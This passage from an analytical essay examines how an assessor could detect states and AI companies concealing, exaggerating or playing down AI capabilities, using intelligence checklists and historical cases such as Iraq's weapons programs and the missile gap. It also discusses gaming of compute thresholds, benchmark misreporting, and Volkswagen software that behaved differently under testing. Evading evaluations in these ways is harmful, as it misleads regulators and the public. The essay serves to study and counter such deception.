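But these answers could not distinguish a hoax from sabotage. The United States and Israel had reasons to want the plant destroyed, and either would probably have denied burning it. The last checklist would have been more useful, particularly its questions about conflicting sources and missing evidence. On March 16 the Roanoke Times, a Virginia newspaper, reported the Pentagon's claim of massive damage but added that others said the chemical production building was still standing and its roof seemed intact. A fire that destroyed the plant would probably have left more visible damage. This only suggested a hoax, since a fire can ruin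 equipment inside a building that remains standing, and the newspaper reported that American satellites indicated enough destruction to prevent production.

On March 19 a French company exposed the trick by disclosing better pictures, taken by the Spot satellite, in which the plant's main structures appeared untouched. The company said the photographs showed some black traces on what seemed to be storage buildings, about 800 yards from the main plant. The Roanoke Times' *Libyans Detain Chemical Plant Fire Suspects* reported the disclosure and quoted Libya's ambassador to Italy, who was still describing "damage of great proportions".

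The images discredited Libya's account of the damage, but an accidental fire that Libya exaggerated could have looked the same from above. The evidence that Libya staged the fire is more circumstantial. NTI notes reports that convoys of trucks, presumably carrying chemicals, left the plant just before the fire, and that the workers received an unexpected holiday. People who retell the story often add that the Libyans painted burn marks on the buildings and burned tires to make smoke. NTI mentions neither detail, and the case for a hoax doesn't depend on them.

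An assessor without satellites could use the same method on some AI claims by buying commercial satellite images. If a state claimed that a fire had destroyed a large data center, for example, the images might show that the roof and cooling equipment were intact. Such images would be little help if a company claimed to have deleted a dangerous model, since a copy could be on any suitable server. *Toward Practical Cyber Counter Deception* makes a related criticism of Whaley's work, arguing that parallels from historical military deception fall short in cyberspace, which is not a physical place.

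### The limits of the checklists

The checklists don't weight the answers or set a threshold for concluding that a subject is deceptive, so two assessors could agree on every answer and still reach different conclusions. Counting the suspicious answers wouldn't resolve such a disagreement, because some are much better evidence than others.

Finding a motive is especially weak evidence, because almost any powerful state or leading AI company would gain something from a false belief about its models. Suppose, with invented figures, that an assessor would find a motive in 95% of subjects that are deceiving and in 90% of those that are not:

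Likelihood ratio if the assessor finds a motive: 0.95 ÷ 0.90 ≈ 1.06

Likelihood ratio if the assessor finds none: 0.05 ÷ 0.10 = 0.5

If the probability of deception was 10% beforehand, finding a motive raises it only to about 10.5%, while finding no motive lowers it to about 5%. Asking about motive is therefore more useful for clearing subjects than for incriminating them, although it will rarely clear anyone.

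A suspicious set of answers shows only that deception is possible. The Mind Collection illustrates this with the film *Interstellar*, in which a stranded astronaut falsifies data about a planet so that a spacecraft will come for him. Under the checklists, he has a powerful motive and the ability to falsify the data, and the crew has no way to verify them. But the article concedes that much of this also applies to another scientist, who sent promising data from a different planet. The answers would have given the crew good reason to be cautious about both but little help in choosing between them.

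An assessor who is already convinced of deception can also use the lists to explain away any result, treating a clean record as evidence that the subject hides things well and agreement between sources as evidence that it coordinates them well. Heuer warned that once an analyst assumes deception, the hypothesis becomes "almost immune to disconfirmation". He thought this had happened at the CIA in its long dispute over whether the Soviet defector Yuri Nosenko was genuine.

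Heuer also described Whaley's ten sets of captured war plans, five fake and five genuine. The recipients accepted all five fakes and rejected four of the genuine plans, so they were right only once in ten. Ten cases are too few to establish an error rate, but these recipients were certainly capable of suspicion and directed it at the wrong documents.

It is uncertain whether the checklists make analysts more accurate. In describing them, Heuer and Pherson cite analysts' experience rather than a trial comparing people who used the lists with people who did not. In 2010 the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reported on a workshop about other behavioral science tools for intelligence work and noted that none of those discussed had been carefully evaluated in the field. A fair trial of the checklists would have to include honest subjects as well as deceptive ones,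 because otherwise a list that made people suspicious of everyone would get a perfect score.

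## Why states and companies would misrepresent their AI

Nearly every subject has some motive to deceive, so it is more useful to ask whom it would want to mislead and in which direction. The assessor can then decide which statements to discount and which to take more seriously than usual. The table gives likely answers, with a military parallel where no public case involves a state's frontier AI.

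| Subject and distortion | Audience | Gain | Cost of exposure | Documented instance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State hides | Rival governments, inspectors | Surprise, or time to build before rivals react | Sanctions, sabotage or a military strike | The United States concealed its ability to track Soviet submarines |
| State exaggerates | Rivals, allies, its own public | Deterrence, prestige, wasted spending by rivals | Rivals may ignore its next threat, even a true one | Soviet warships looked stronger than they were, perhaps unintentionally |
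| State plays down | Rivals, export-control officials | Rivals relax and leave controls loose | Tighter controls and lasting distrust | Germany passed off new air force units as an advertising business in the 1920s |
| Company hides | Competitors, regulators, suppliers | A longer lead, fewer legal duties, continued access | Fines, lawsuits, loss of access | US agencies allege that Chinese developers disguised their use of American models |
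| Company exaggerates | Investors, customers, recruits | Money, sales and staff | Fraud charges, lost customers | US regulators penalized two investment advisers in 2024 for false claims about using AI |
| Company plays down | Regulators, courts, the public | Lighter regulation, less liability | Fines, and proof in court that it knew of a danger | None established for a frontier model |

Successful deception leaves no public record until someone exposes it, so the gaps in the last column are poor evidence that such deception is rare.

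### What states could gain

States hide weapons programs partly because rivals may attack the ones they discover. Godson and Wirtz cite Iraq's nuclear complex at Osirak, which Israel bombed in 1981 before it could contribute to a weapon. A government that feared sabotage or air strikes against its data centers would have a similar reason to hide its best model. It might also fear that a rival who learned of the model would start a crash program.

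Godson and Wirtz thought states would be especially tempted to cheat on multilateral treaties, because the other members are unlikely to abandon a whole agreement over a suspicion. No treaty yet limits how capable an AI model may be, so this motive mostly concerns the future. But the United States already restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and a Chinese developer that had obtained restricted chips would want to conceal them. The same controls give China a reason to exaggerate. If a Chinese laboratory seems to have built an excellent model with very few chips, the controls look futile, and the United States may be more willing to drop them. An assessor therefore can't tell from a state's interest in export controls alone whether it will conceal or exaggerate.

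A state may hide an AI capability to surprise rivals, or display or exaggerate one to deter them or gain prestige. A ministry that wants a bigger budget may also give its own leaders inflated figures, which they then repeat to foreigners in good faith.

Godson and Wirtz write that authoritarian governments regularly use denial and deception to govern, while democracies use them mostly in wartime. But they also credit Israel and India with sophisticated deception to protect their nuclear programs, so an assessor shouldn't rule out deception by democracies in peacetime.

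### When a state reveals a secret weapon

A weapon can deter a rival only if the rival knows about it, but some weapons stop working once the rival knows. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long 2017) describes one such case. In the 1960s, the United States could track Soviet missile submarines, but it kept this secret because the Soviets might make the submarines quieter if they found out. A spy ring eventually revealed the secret, and the United States took years to recover part of the ability it had lost.

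Green and Long proposed that a government deciding whether to reveal a capability should consider whether it has a substitute and how easily the rival could counter it. If the capability is irreplaceable and easy to counter, the government should hide it. East German intelligence sources described CANOPY WING, an American program of the early 1980s meant to disrupt Soviet military command systems. The Soviets could probably have fixed the weaknesses it exploited fairly cheaply, and the United States never hinted that it existed. In contrast, after the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet radio traffic to show that Moscow was lying. The interception method was useful but not unique, and the Soviet air defense forces were likely to resist an expensive overhaul of their communications.

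In *Conceal or Reveal*, Green and Long (2020) applied this reasoning to long peacetime rivalries and concluded that states are more likely to signal a secret capability if it could be duplicated and the adversary may struggle to respond.

A state can also reveal what a weapon does and lie about how it works. Green and Long thought the United States had probably done this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s, letting the Soviets learn that the technology was real but feeding them misleading details. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system to counter stealth. The naval strategist Holmes (2020) recommends the same combination in *Article Review 145*, a review of Green and Long's work. Holmes also recalls that the Soviet navy crowded missiles, guns and antennae onto the decks of its ships, while the American navy kept superior missiles out of sight in the hull. The Soviet ships impressed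 observers more.

Rivals may also waste money on a threat they only partly understand. *Selective Disclosure*, Mahnken's study of American defense strategy, considers revealing information to cause such waste. A state therefore has a reason to exaggerate its AI capabilities even when it does not want to deter anyone.

Suppose a government's AI model has found fifty unknown flaws in the software of a rival's power grid. Under Green and Long's theory, the government should hide the flaws, because the rival could repair them once it knew about them. But the government can let the rival know that the model exists, because the rival would still have to search all its own code before it could protect itself, and the government could probably train a similar model. An assessor should therefore expect states to talk more freely about impressive models than about what those models have found. Anthropic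 and OpenAI followed this pattern when they announced weaknesses in cryptography without naming the algorithms, although this is only one case and involves companies rather than states.

A state could also show convincingly what its AI can do while hiding the methods and resources behind it. For example, it could publish a computer-checked solution to a famous mathematical problem. Anyone could confirm the solution without learning how the model found it or how much computing it used.

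The theory fits AI less well in other respects. With most secret weapons, the main danger of disclosure is a countermeasure. With AI it may be imitation, because rivals who learn that an approach works will know it is worth trying. This favors secrecy even when no countermeasure exists. But if rivals will match a model within six months anyway, secrecy protects at most six months of advantage. Green and Long also wrote about capabilities that a government controls, and tested their argument on the Cold War contest over submarines. Companies own the leading American AI models, and may reveal what their government would prefer to keep secret.

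### When civilian and military uses look alike

Some technologies make it easier than others to hide military work. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares technologies by how easily an outsider can distinguish military from civilian use. A battleship is hard to pass off as a cargo ship, but a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. When the two uses look alike, a state can hide forbidden work in a facility that also has a civilian purpose.

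Vaynman and Volpe also argued that when armies and industries use a technology everywhere, states refuse inspections because an inspector who comes to check one thing may learn secrets about many others. Military and civilian nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, but nuclear technology has few uses, and states have accepted intrusive inspections of it. Vaynman and Volpe called the worst combination a "dead zone", in which inspectors need to see a great deal and states can't risk showing it. They examined 24 military technologies and found that states had failed to reach arms control agreements on almost all of those in the dead zone, including drones and cyber weapons.

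They expected AI to fall into it too. They had four tests of whether outsiders can tell the uses apart, and AI does badly on at least three:

- **Physical appearance.** The same chips in the same kind of building can train a customer-service model or a targeting model.
- **Development.** Both can start from one general-purpose model and diverge only in the last stage of training.
- **Speed of conversion.** A developer can retrain an existing model for a new purpose far faster than a shipyard can turn a cargo ship into a warship.
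- **Deployment.** This is more promising for an assessor, because armed forces may run their models on separate networks or attach them to recognizable weapons.

Commercial and military AI have overlapped in Chinese research. Researchers used the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's commercial models to train systems for Chinese defense, according to a Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents carried in AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). No outsider could have recognized the American models as military technology by examining them. But the researchers described the work in papers and patents, so people don't always disguise a technology that is easy to disguise.

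Vaynman and Volpe counted agreements, so their data support the claim that states struggle to control such technologies but don't show how often states lie about them. Their argument also explains why an honest state might refuse inspection. A government with nothing to hide can't easily prove that its data center does only civilian work, and it has good reasons to keep inspectors out. Suppose, with invented figures, that 95% of states with a secret military project would refuse an inspection and 80% of the others would too. The likelihood ratio for a refusal is then 0.95 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.2, so a refusal is very weak evidence of a secret project.

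Vaynman and Volpe concluded that efforts to control AI would face insurmountable challenges. This is probably too pessimistic about rules that limit the amount of computing, since an inspector can measure that without knowing what the computing is for. Harack and colleagues thought states could verify some rules for data centers within a few years. Vaynman and Volpe suggested regulating what states do with AI, which is easier to observe, but a violation would then be discovered only after the damage was done.

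### What companies could gain

Investors, customers and job applicants reward a company that seems to be ahead. A start-up may need to look like a leader to raise the money to become one, and talented researchers prefer to work where the best models are.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, has punished companies for exaggerating their use of AI. In March 2024 it announced settlements with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, which paid a total of $400,000 without admitting or denying its findings. Delphia had told clients that it used AI to analyze their data and pick investments, but the SEC found that it did not have this ability. Global Predictions had called itself the first regulated AI financial adviser.

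A more serious case concerned Nate, a shopping app that was supposed to complete purchases automatically. In April 2025 federal prosecutors charged its founder, Albert Saniger, with fraud. They alleged that he had raised more than $40 million on claims about the app's AI, when its automation rate was effectively zero and contract workers in the Philippines completed the purchases by hand.

Cases like these show that companies can be penalized for exaggerating, but they are a poor guide to whether frontier developers would be. The investigators only had to establish whether the companies used AI as they claimed. It would be much harder to prove that a company with a powerful model had overstated the model's reliability by a third.

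Regulators give companies the opposite incentive. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, and puts extra duties on its provider, if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Engineers estimate this number by multiplying six by the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the model) and by the number of tokens (the word fragments it is trained on). For a model with 100 billion parameters:

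15 trillion tokens: 6 × (100 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 9.0 × 10^24, below the threshold

18 trillion tokens: 6 × (100 × 10^9) × (18 × 10^12) = 1.08 × 10^25, above it

A developer that trained a model on 15 trillion tokens and later on another 3 trillion could avoid the presumption by not counting the second stage. Capability thresholds create a similar incentive. If a certain score on a test of biological knowledge would delay a release, the company has a reason to prefer a test on which the model scores lower.

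Fear of liability can lead a company to avoid learning whether its models are dangerous. An internal report that a model helps users make weapons could appear in court after an attack, so a cautious lawyer might advise against commissioning the test that would produce it. The company could then truthfully say that it had no evidence of danger.

Security is the most respectable reason to hide something. A company that discloses exactly what an unreleased model can do and where the model is stored helps thieves. This is a stronger reason to keep technical details from the public than from a trusted evaluator.

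### Comparing what each audience hears

One company can have all these motives at once. Suppose it tells investors in May that its agent finishes 80% of week-long software projects without help. In June it tells a regulator that the same model can't reliably carry out long sequences of actions, and so couldn't conduct a cyberattack. An assessor can compare the two accounts without secret information, and the company can't easily prevent this because it needs to convince both investors and the regulator.

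A company's statements to different audiences can be compared fairly only if they concern the same version of the model at about the same time, under similar conditions. Even then, a difference between them may have an innocent explanation. For example, a model may do better at programming than at cyberattacks because software projects often have automatic checks that let an agent find its mistakes, while one mistake in a cyberattack may alert the defenders. The assessor should ask the company to explain the difference and look for test results that would confirm the explanation. If the company has no good explanation, it has probably misled at least one audience, even if the assessor can't tell which.

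Formal documents are the best to compare, because false statements in them can bring penalties. Comparing a stock market filing with a written answer to a regulator is more useful than comparing two interviews.

A figure can also mislead people who hear it without its qualifications. The Chinese developer DeepSeek became famous for training its V3 model for about $5.6 million. In its technical report, DeepSeek calculated this figure by multiplying 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. It stated that the figure covered only the official training run and excluded earlier research and experiments, but many non-specialists heard only that China had built a leading model for that amount. DeepSeek benefited from the misunderstanding, though it had written nothing false.

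### The dispute over copied models

Accusers have motives too. In September 2026 an advisory from three US security agencies, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies (Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of copying American models on an industrial scale. Distillation means training one model on the answers of another, usually stronger, model. The agencies accepted that it is a legitimate research technique, but complained that the companies had used proxy services to get around regional restrictions and the American developers' terms of use, and had extracted billions of tokens in millions of requests.

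Good evidence supports the claim that Chinese developers train on the outputs of American AI models. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carried a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, and some of the researchers involved had described the practice themselves. A team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and turned them into 10,750 training examples for an Alibaba model. Alibaba researchers wrote in April 2025 that they had used two OpenAI models to generate training material. But published experiments don't show that anyone used fraudulent accounts, or how much copying took place.

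The agencies went further and called distillation the core of the six companies' development strategy. They inferred this from the scale and sophistication of the copying, which are not enough to establish how important it was. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so even 10 billion copied tokens would be less than 0.1% of the total. A small amount of copied data can still matter a great deal in the last stages of training, when a model learns to reason through problems. The most direct way to measure its importance would be to train the same model with and without the copied data. AsiaOne reported that an American official said Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

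The agencies also judged that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the copying. According to AsiaOne, Chinese government documents encourage distillation but don't instruct companies to distill American models. This makes general awareness plausible, but it is little evidence of whether officials knew about the proxy networks.

For DeepSeek and Moonshot, the advisory lists the models and skills the companies allegedly copied, but it includes no account records that an outsider could check. The dates for DeepSeek also conflict. The agencies wrote that the company copied certain models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, and that R1 came out in early 2025. But the list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of September. DeepSeek updated its models several times, so it could have used these systems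 for later versions, though not within the stated period. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI gave away under a license that permits reuse. The lists look carelessly compiled rather than invented, but an assessor who found the same problems in a Chinese company's report would ask about them.

In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party supported the accusation in a joint report. They found that much of China's "apparent progress" rests on capabilities taken from American models. The report is only partly independent confirmation, because the committees drew on the September advisory. They also obtained documents or briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor, but those companies know more about why Americans use Chinese models than about how Chinese developers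 built them. The committees received classified briefings too, which may contain stronger evidence, but an international assessor can't give much weight to evidence it hasn't seen.

The Chinese government answered the advisory within a day or so. The commerce ministry called the accusations groundless, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry described distillation as a common and neutral technique, said that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and accused Washington of protecting a monopoly. It has a point about a double standard if the American companies did the same thing, but distilling a model released for anyone to use is different from evading a ban. The foreign ministry's spokesperson, Mao Ning, had not read the reports but credited China's progress to self-reliance and open cooperation,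 according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026).

Neither reply, as reported, addressed the proxy networks. Chinese officials had been more accommodating in private, if an American official's account to Reuters is accurate. In talks in Chengdu that July, they defended distillation as standard practice but said they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual property theft. They made no concrete commitments.

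Both governments would have reasons to say these things even if they were false. If Chinese models are good mainly because of copying, Washington can argue that its chip controls are working and that it should now restrict access to models too. The American developers would gain from restrictions on cheaper competitors, and their own records of suspicious accounts are probably the best evidence of copying. The House committees recommended building an American alternative to the Chinese models and penalizing those who copy. China wants to avoid sanctions and take credit for its engineers' work.

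People's Daily Online's *From dark money campaigns to official narratives* (2026), from the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, made the case against the accusers three months before the September advisory. It cited an investigation by the American magazine Wired into Build American AI, a group linked to a political fund whose donors include OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman. According to Wired, marketing agencies offered influencers about $5,000 a video to describe Chinese AI as a threat, and some influencers did not disclose who was paying. The investigation is good evidence that part of the American AI industry was paying to spread alarm about China, but it is not evidence that the advisory was false. A party newspaper also has its own reasons for publicizing the investigation.

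An assessor could reasonably conclude that Chinese developers have trained on the outputs of American models, and that some probably evaded restrictions to do so. The public evidence doesn't establish how much of their progress this explains.

### Statements against interest

A statement that harms the speaker is usually more credible than one that helps. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company would claim to have a better model than its rival in 90% of cases where this was true and 60% where it was false. It would admit to having a worse one in 20% of cases where this was true and 1% where it was false:

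Likelihood ratio for the boast: 0.90 ÷ 0.60 = 1.5

Likelihood ratio for the admission: 0.20 ÷ 0.01 = 20

The difference can disappear when the audience is a regulator, because a company that wants to avoid strict rules for the most capable models may willingly say it is behind. If it would say so in 30% of cases when it was behind and 20% when it was not, the likelihood ratio falls to 1.5, no higher than for the boast.

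In November 2026, Elon Musk said that Grok 4.8, an unreleased model from his company xAI, was "not as good" as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, as International Business Times UK reported in *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026). He admitted this where customers and investors could hear him, so the statement deserves more belief than an ordinary product announcement. But it did him less harm than it seems, since outsiders would have compared the models soon after the release anyway. He also predicted that the next model, Grok 5, would pass Opus 5.5 within two or three months. Because the admission makes him sound honest, listeners may also trust this prediction, which served his interests and had no similar evidence behind it.

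The admission was also vague. A model can be worse overall and still better at one dangerous task, so Musk's remark would not justify a lower estimate of Grok 4.8's ability to write malicious software, for example.

Admissions of danger are hard to interpret. The House committees described Anthropic's Mythos Preview as a model "deemed too dangerous for general release". Holding back a product costs a company sales, which makes the warning more credible, but the company also signals to investors and governments that it has built something extraordinary. An assessor should consider what the company gave up, and for how long, as well as what it said.

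The Alibaba paper of April 2025 is better evidence than any of these. It says the team trained on the output of OpenAI's models, although OpenAI's terms restrict using that output to develop competitors. The team was describing its method to other researchers more than a year before the US advisory, and had little to gain by inventing that detail.

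## What past concealment and bluffing show

An assessor needs to know a subject's motives and what it did when it had similar motives before. The checklist of past opposition practices covers this past behavior but not how much weight to give it. The following cases give some idea.

| Case | Hidden or shown | Channels | What exposed it | Time to exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's nuclear program before 1991 | Hid several methods of enriching uranium | Declarations to inspectors, control of sites | Inspections after a lost war, then a defector | About ten years, and four more for the details |
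| Soviet bombers and missiles, 1955–1961 | Showed a stronger force than it had | Air displays, speeches, space launches | Spy planes and satellites | About one year for bombers, four for missiles |
| Soviet biological weapons | Hid an illegal program in civilian institutes | Diplomats, scientists, medical reports | A defector | About 15 years |
| Volkswagen's diesel cars | Hid high emissions | Official laboratory tests | Independent tests on the road | About seven years |
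| Meta's Llama 4 | Showed the score of a version the public couldn't download | A company announcement, a public leaderboard | Users and the leaderboard's operators | Days |

Deception was exposed fastest when outsiders could examine the model or facility directly. Anyone could download Llama 4 and test it, but foreigners had no such access to Soviet weapons institutes. The table omits cases that were never exposed, so it probably makes deception look easier to catch than it is.

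### Iraq before and after 1991

Iraq began a formal uranium enrichment program in the early 1980s. By November 1990, American intelligence agencies had still not detected a coordinated effort to build a nuclear weapon, and judged that Iraq probably wouldn't have one until the late 1990s. After the 1991 Gulf War, they learned that Iraq had been much closer to a weapon than almost anyone expected, according to the WMD Commission's *Case Study* of Iraq, published in 2005. President George W. Bush had set up the commission to find out why the agencies had later overestimated Iraq's weapons programs.

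Iraq tried to keep its nuclear program secret after losing the Gulf War. Hussein Kamil, who ran the country's military industries, ordered officials to collect the incriminating documents and equipment and move them around the country. In the early summer of 1991, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) confronted Iraq with evidence of enrichment components. Iraq then admitted to large enrichment programs but continued to hide the extent of its work on centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. It made a fuller disclosure only after Kamil defected in 1995 and inspectors received a large collection of documents.

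By then Iraq had little left to hide. After the American invasion, the Iraq Survey Group searched the country for weapons of mass destruction from May 2003 to September 2004, according to *Finding the Truth* by Duelfer, the group's leader. The group concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear program in 1991. Iraq had also begun destroying its other banned weapons that year and had none by 1996, according to PBS's *Report Shows No WMD in Iraq*. The group did find a small number of old, abandoned chemical munitions. Iraq had therefore spent four years concealing a nuclear program that no longer existed. Its lies were good evidence about its past weapons programs, but analysts also used them to judge what Iraq still had.

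American analysts were determined not to miss a program again. Through the 1990s they reported no firm evidence that Iraq had restarted its nuclear work. A 1997 assessment estimated that Iraq would need five to seven years to produce enough material for a weapon, but analysts couldn't tell whether that period had already begun. The end of inspections in 1998 gave Iraq more opportunity to cheat, but it wasn't evidence that Iraq was cheating.

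In March 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy high-strength aluminum alloy tubes. The CIA thought the tubes were for centrifuges. The Department of Energy, which had the government's main nuclear experts, thought they were more likely for 81-millimeter rockets, and the IAEA agreed. The tubes had exactly the same dimensions and material as those in rockets Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. But the U.S. Army's experts on conventional weapons considered them a poor choice for rockets, which made the CIA more confident in its centrifuge theory. CIA analysts suggested that the rocket explanation was probably a "cover story".

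In October 2002, US intelligence agencies judged in a joint estimate that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program and had mobile facilities for making biological agents. They also judged that it probably had chemical weapons, possibly as much as 500 metric tons. The claim about mobile facilities came almost entirely from one source, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. The WMD Commission found that CIA analysts had relied on him too heavily because his stories agreed with what they already believed.

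After the invasion, the Survey Group concluded that the tubes were for rockets. Some Iraqis explained that engineers had asked for unusually precise tubes because earlier rockets were inaccurate. Others had tightened the specifications to look effective to a demanding boss. These reasons didn't explain why Iraq had accepted lower-quality local tubes for the same rockets shortly before the war. A true explanation can leave some facts unexplained, particularly when it involves frightened officials.

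The commission criticized analysts for letting their suspicion of Iraq turn into a presumption and for demanding proof that Iraq had no weapons, though it didn't blame them for the suspicion itself, given Iraq's record. Some analysts treated evidence against their view as a sign that Iraq was hiding things well.

The mistake is easier to see in numbers. Suppose, with invented figures, that Iraq's record raises the probability that it has hidden weapons from 20% to 60%. A round of inspections has a 40% chance of finding such weapons if they exist, and inspectors find nothing:

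Likelihood ratio for finding nothing: 0.60 ÷ 1.00 = 0.6

Odds on hidden weapons: 6 to 4 before, 3.6 to 4 after (a probability of 60% becomes 47%)

A second, independent round that also found nothing would lower the probability to 35%. Even if Iraq concealed weapons so well that inspectors had no chance of finding them, the likelihood ratio would be 1 and the probability would stay at 60% rather than rise. UN inspectors returned in November 2002 and carried out more than 700 inspections before the war without finding a stockpile, which should have made analysts at least somewhat less confident.

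Iraq's behavior made the analysts' task harder. Saddam Hussein later told an FBI interrogator that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weakness than about the American reaction to his refusal to admit inspectors. He therefore had a reason to seem dangerous even without the weapons. The commission also accepted that only a handful of Saddam's advisers knew about some of his decisions to halt work and destroy weapons, so even a well-placed spy might not have been able to establish whether Iraq still had them.

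Two outside experts, Godson and Wirtz, made a similar judgment in 2000. They wrote that nobody seemed to believe Iraq was complying with its UN obligations, and compared it with Germany in the 1920s, when Allied inspectors accepted innocent explanations for real violations. At the end of that inspection, Commander Fanshawe, a British naval officer, told his German counterpart that he had not believed a word. The precedent was a sensible reason to keep inspecting Iraq, but it couldn't show whether Iraq still had weapons.

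A state that has hidden a weapons program can sometimes convince others that it has ended it. South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons, dismantled them, and disclosed the program in 1993. It gave IAEA inspectors its production records and wide access to sites and people. Iraq also destroyed many of its weapons, but it did so in secret and without records good enough to convince inspectors, so it was hard to tell its true statements from its earlier false ones.

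A record of deception should therefore raise an assessor's starting estimate and prompt a closer search. The results of that search must be able to lower the estimate as well as raise it.

### The bomber and missile gaps

The Soviet Union exaggerated its military strength in the 1950s. At an air show near Moscow in July 1955, Western observers counted 28 new long-range bombers, but the Soviet air force had reportedly flown some of them past twice. American officials began to fear a "bomber gap". The U-2 spy plane started flying over the Soviet Union in July 1956 and soon supplied better evidence. According to the military history website Weapons and Warfare, the estimate fell from 700 advanced bombers to about 125.

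Fear of missiles replaced fear of bombers. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a version of a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. Because the rocket was real, his claim about numbers was more believable.

| American estimate | Soviet intercontinental missiles |
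|---|---|
| Air Force, late 1957, for 1960 | 500 |
| CIA, early 1960, for the end of 1960 | 36 |
| CIA, early 1960, for mid-1961 | 100 |
| National estimate before September 1961 | 140–200 |
| National estimate of September 1961 | 10–25 |

The United States was ahead throughout the supposed missile gap, when the Soviet Union had only about four missiles. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* says that the Soviet Union had deployed only two missiles by the end of 1960, while a later American estimate published by the State Department put the full deployment of the first Soviet type at four launchers.

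Satellite photographs did most to correct the estimates of the Soviet missile force. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, had already reported that the force was weak. His reports had little immediate effect because they contradicted what analysts expected and his reliability was still uncertain, according to Weapons and Warfare.

The Soviet Union was only partly responsible for the error. Its secrecy left American analysts with little to count, so they forecast how many missiles Soviet factories could produce. In its figure for 1960, for instance, the CIA assumed an "orderly" rate of production. The Air Force, which stood to receive more missiles and bombers, made some of the highest estimates. In a 1968 draft paper in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'*, the agency maintained that the national estimates had contributed to the crisis but hadn't caused it, a conclusion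 that also served its own interests.

An assessor reviewing a country's record on AI should make the same distinction. If a foreign think tank predicted that a country would have a million advanced chips by a certain date and the country had only 200,000, the mistake counts against the country only if its officials encouraged the prediction.

The bluff probably hurt the Soviet Union in the end. The United States deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles during the 1960s, partly because politicians had spent years promising to close a missile gap that didn't exist.

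### The Soviet biological program

The Soviet Union hid its biological weapons program, so the missile gap, which showed Moscow's tendency to exaggerate, would have been poor preparation for detecting it. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such weapons, and then greatly expanded its work on them. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes that supposedly developed vaccines and other medicines. The program employed tens of thousands of people, but the treaty had no provision for inspections.

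In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. American officials suspected an accident at a military laboratory, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. In 1988 Soviet doctors presented the meat story to scientists in the United States. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and prominent opponent of biological weapons, found it plausible.

The larger secret came out the next year, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described the program. American and British experts visited several institutes in 1991, but their hosts still denied making weapons. In 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged that the program had existed. Another senior official, Ken Alibek, moved to the United States that year and gave a fuller account.

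Meselson then led a team to Sverdlovsk and found out where the victims had been when they were exposed. Most had been in a narrow zone downwind of the military laboratory on a single day. The method needed only interviews, official lists, and weather records, but the team couldn't have used it while the city was closed to foreigners.

The American government was probably wrong about another Soviet biological weapon during the same period. In 1981 it accused the Soviet Union of supplying toxins that fell as "yellow rain" on villages in Southeast Asia. Meselson and other scientists found that samples of the yellow spots were largely pollen from bee droppings. The Soviet record was the same for both accusations, so it couldn't help anyone tell which was true.

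### Volkswagen's emissions software

From 2008, Volkswagen deceived regulators in the United States by selling diesel cars with software that could recognize the emissions test the regulators had designed. During the test, a car's wheels turn on rollers while the steering wheel hardly moves. The software monitored the steering wheel, speed, running time, and air pressure, and fully switched on the pollution controls when these matched the test pattern. On the road, it reduced the controls, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

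Researchers exposed Volkswagen's deception without looking for it. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit, hoped to show that diesel cars built for strict American rules were clean in ordinary driving. In 2013 it hired engineers at West Virginia University to drive three cars in California with portable measuring equipment. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. Both Volkswagens had passed the engineers' tests in a state laboratory.

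This was strong evidence that the cars behaved differently outside the laboratory, but it didn't prove that Volkswagen had intended it. The company blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions, and in December 2014 it recalled cars to update their software. California's regulators retested the repaired cars and found that emissions were still too high. Volkswagen admitted to the cheating in September 2015, after regulators threatened not to approve the next year's models. About 11 million cars worldwide had the cheating software.

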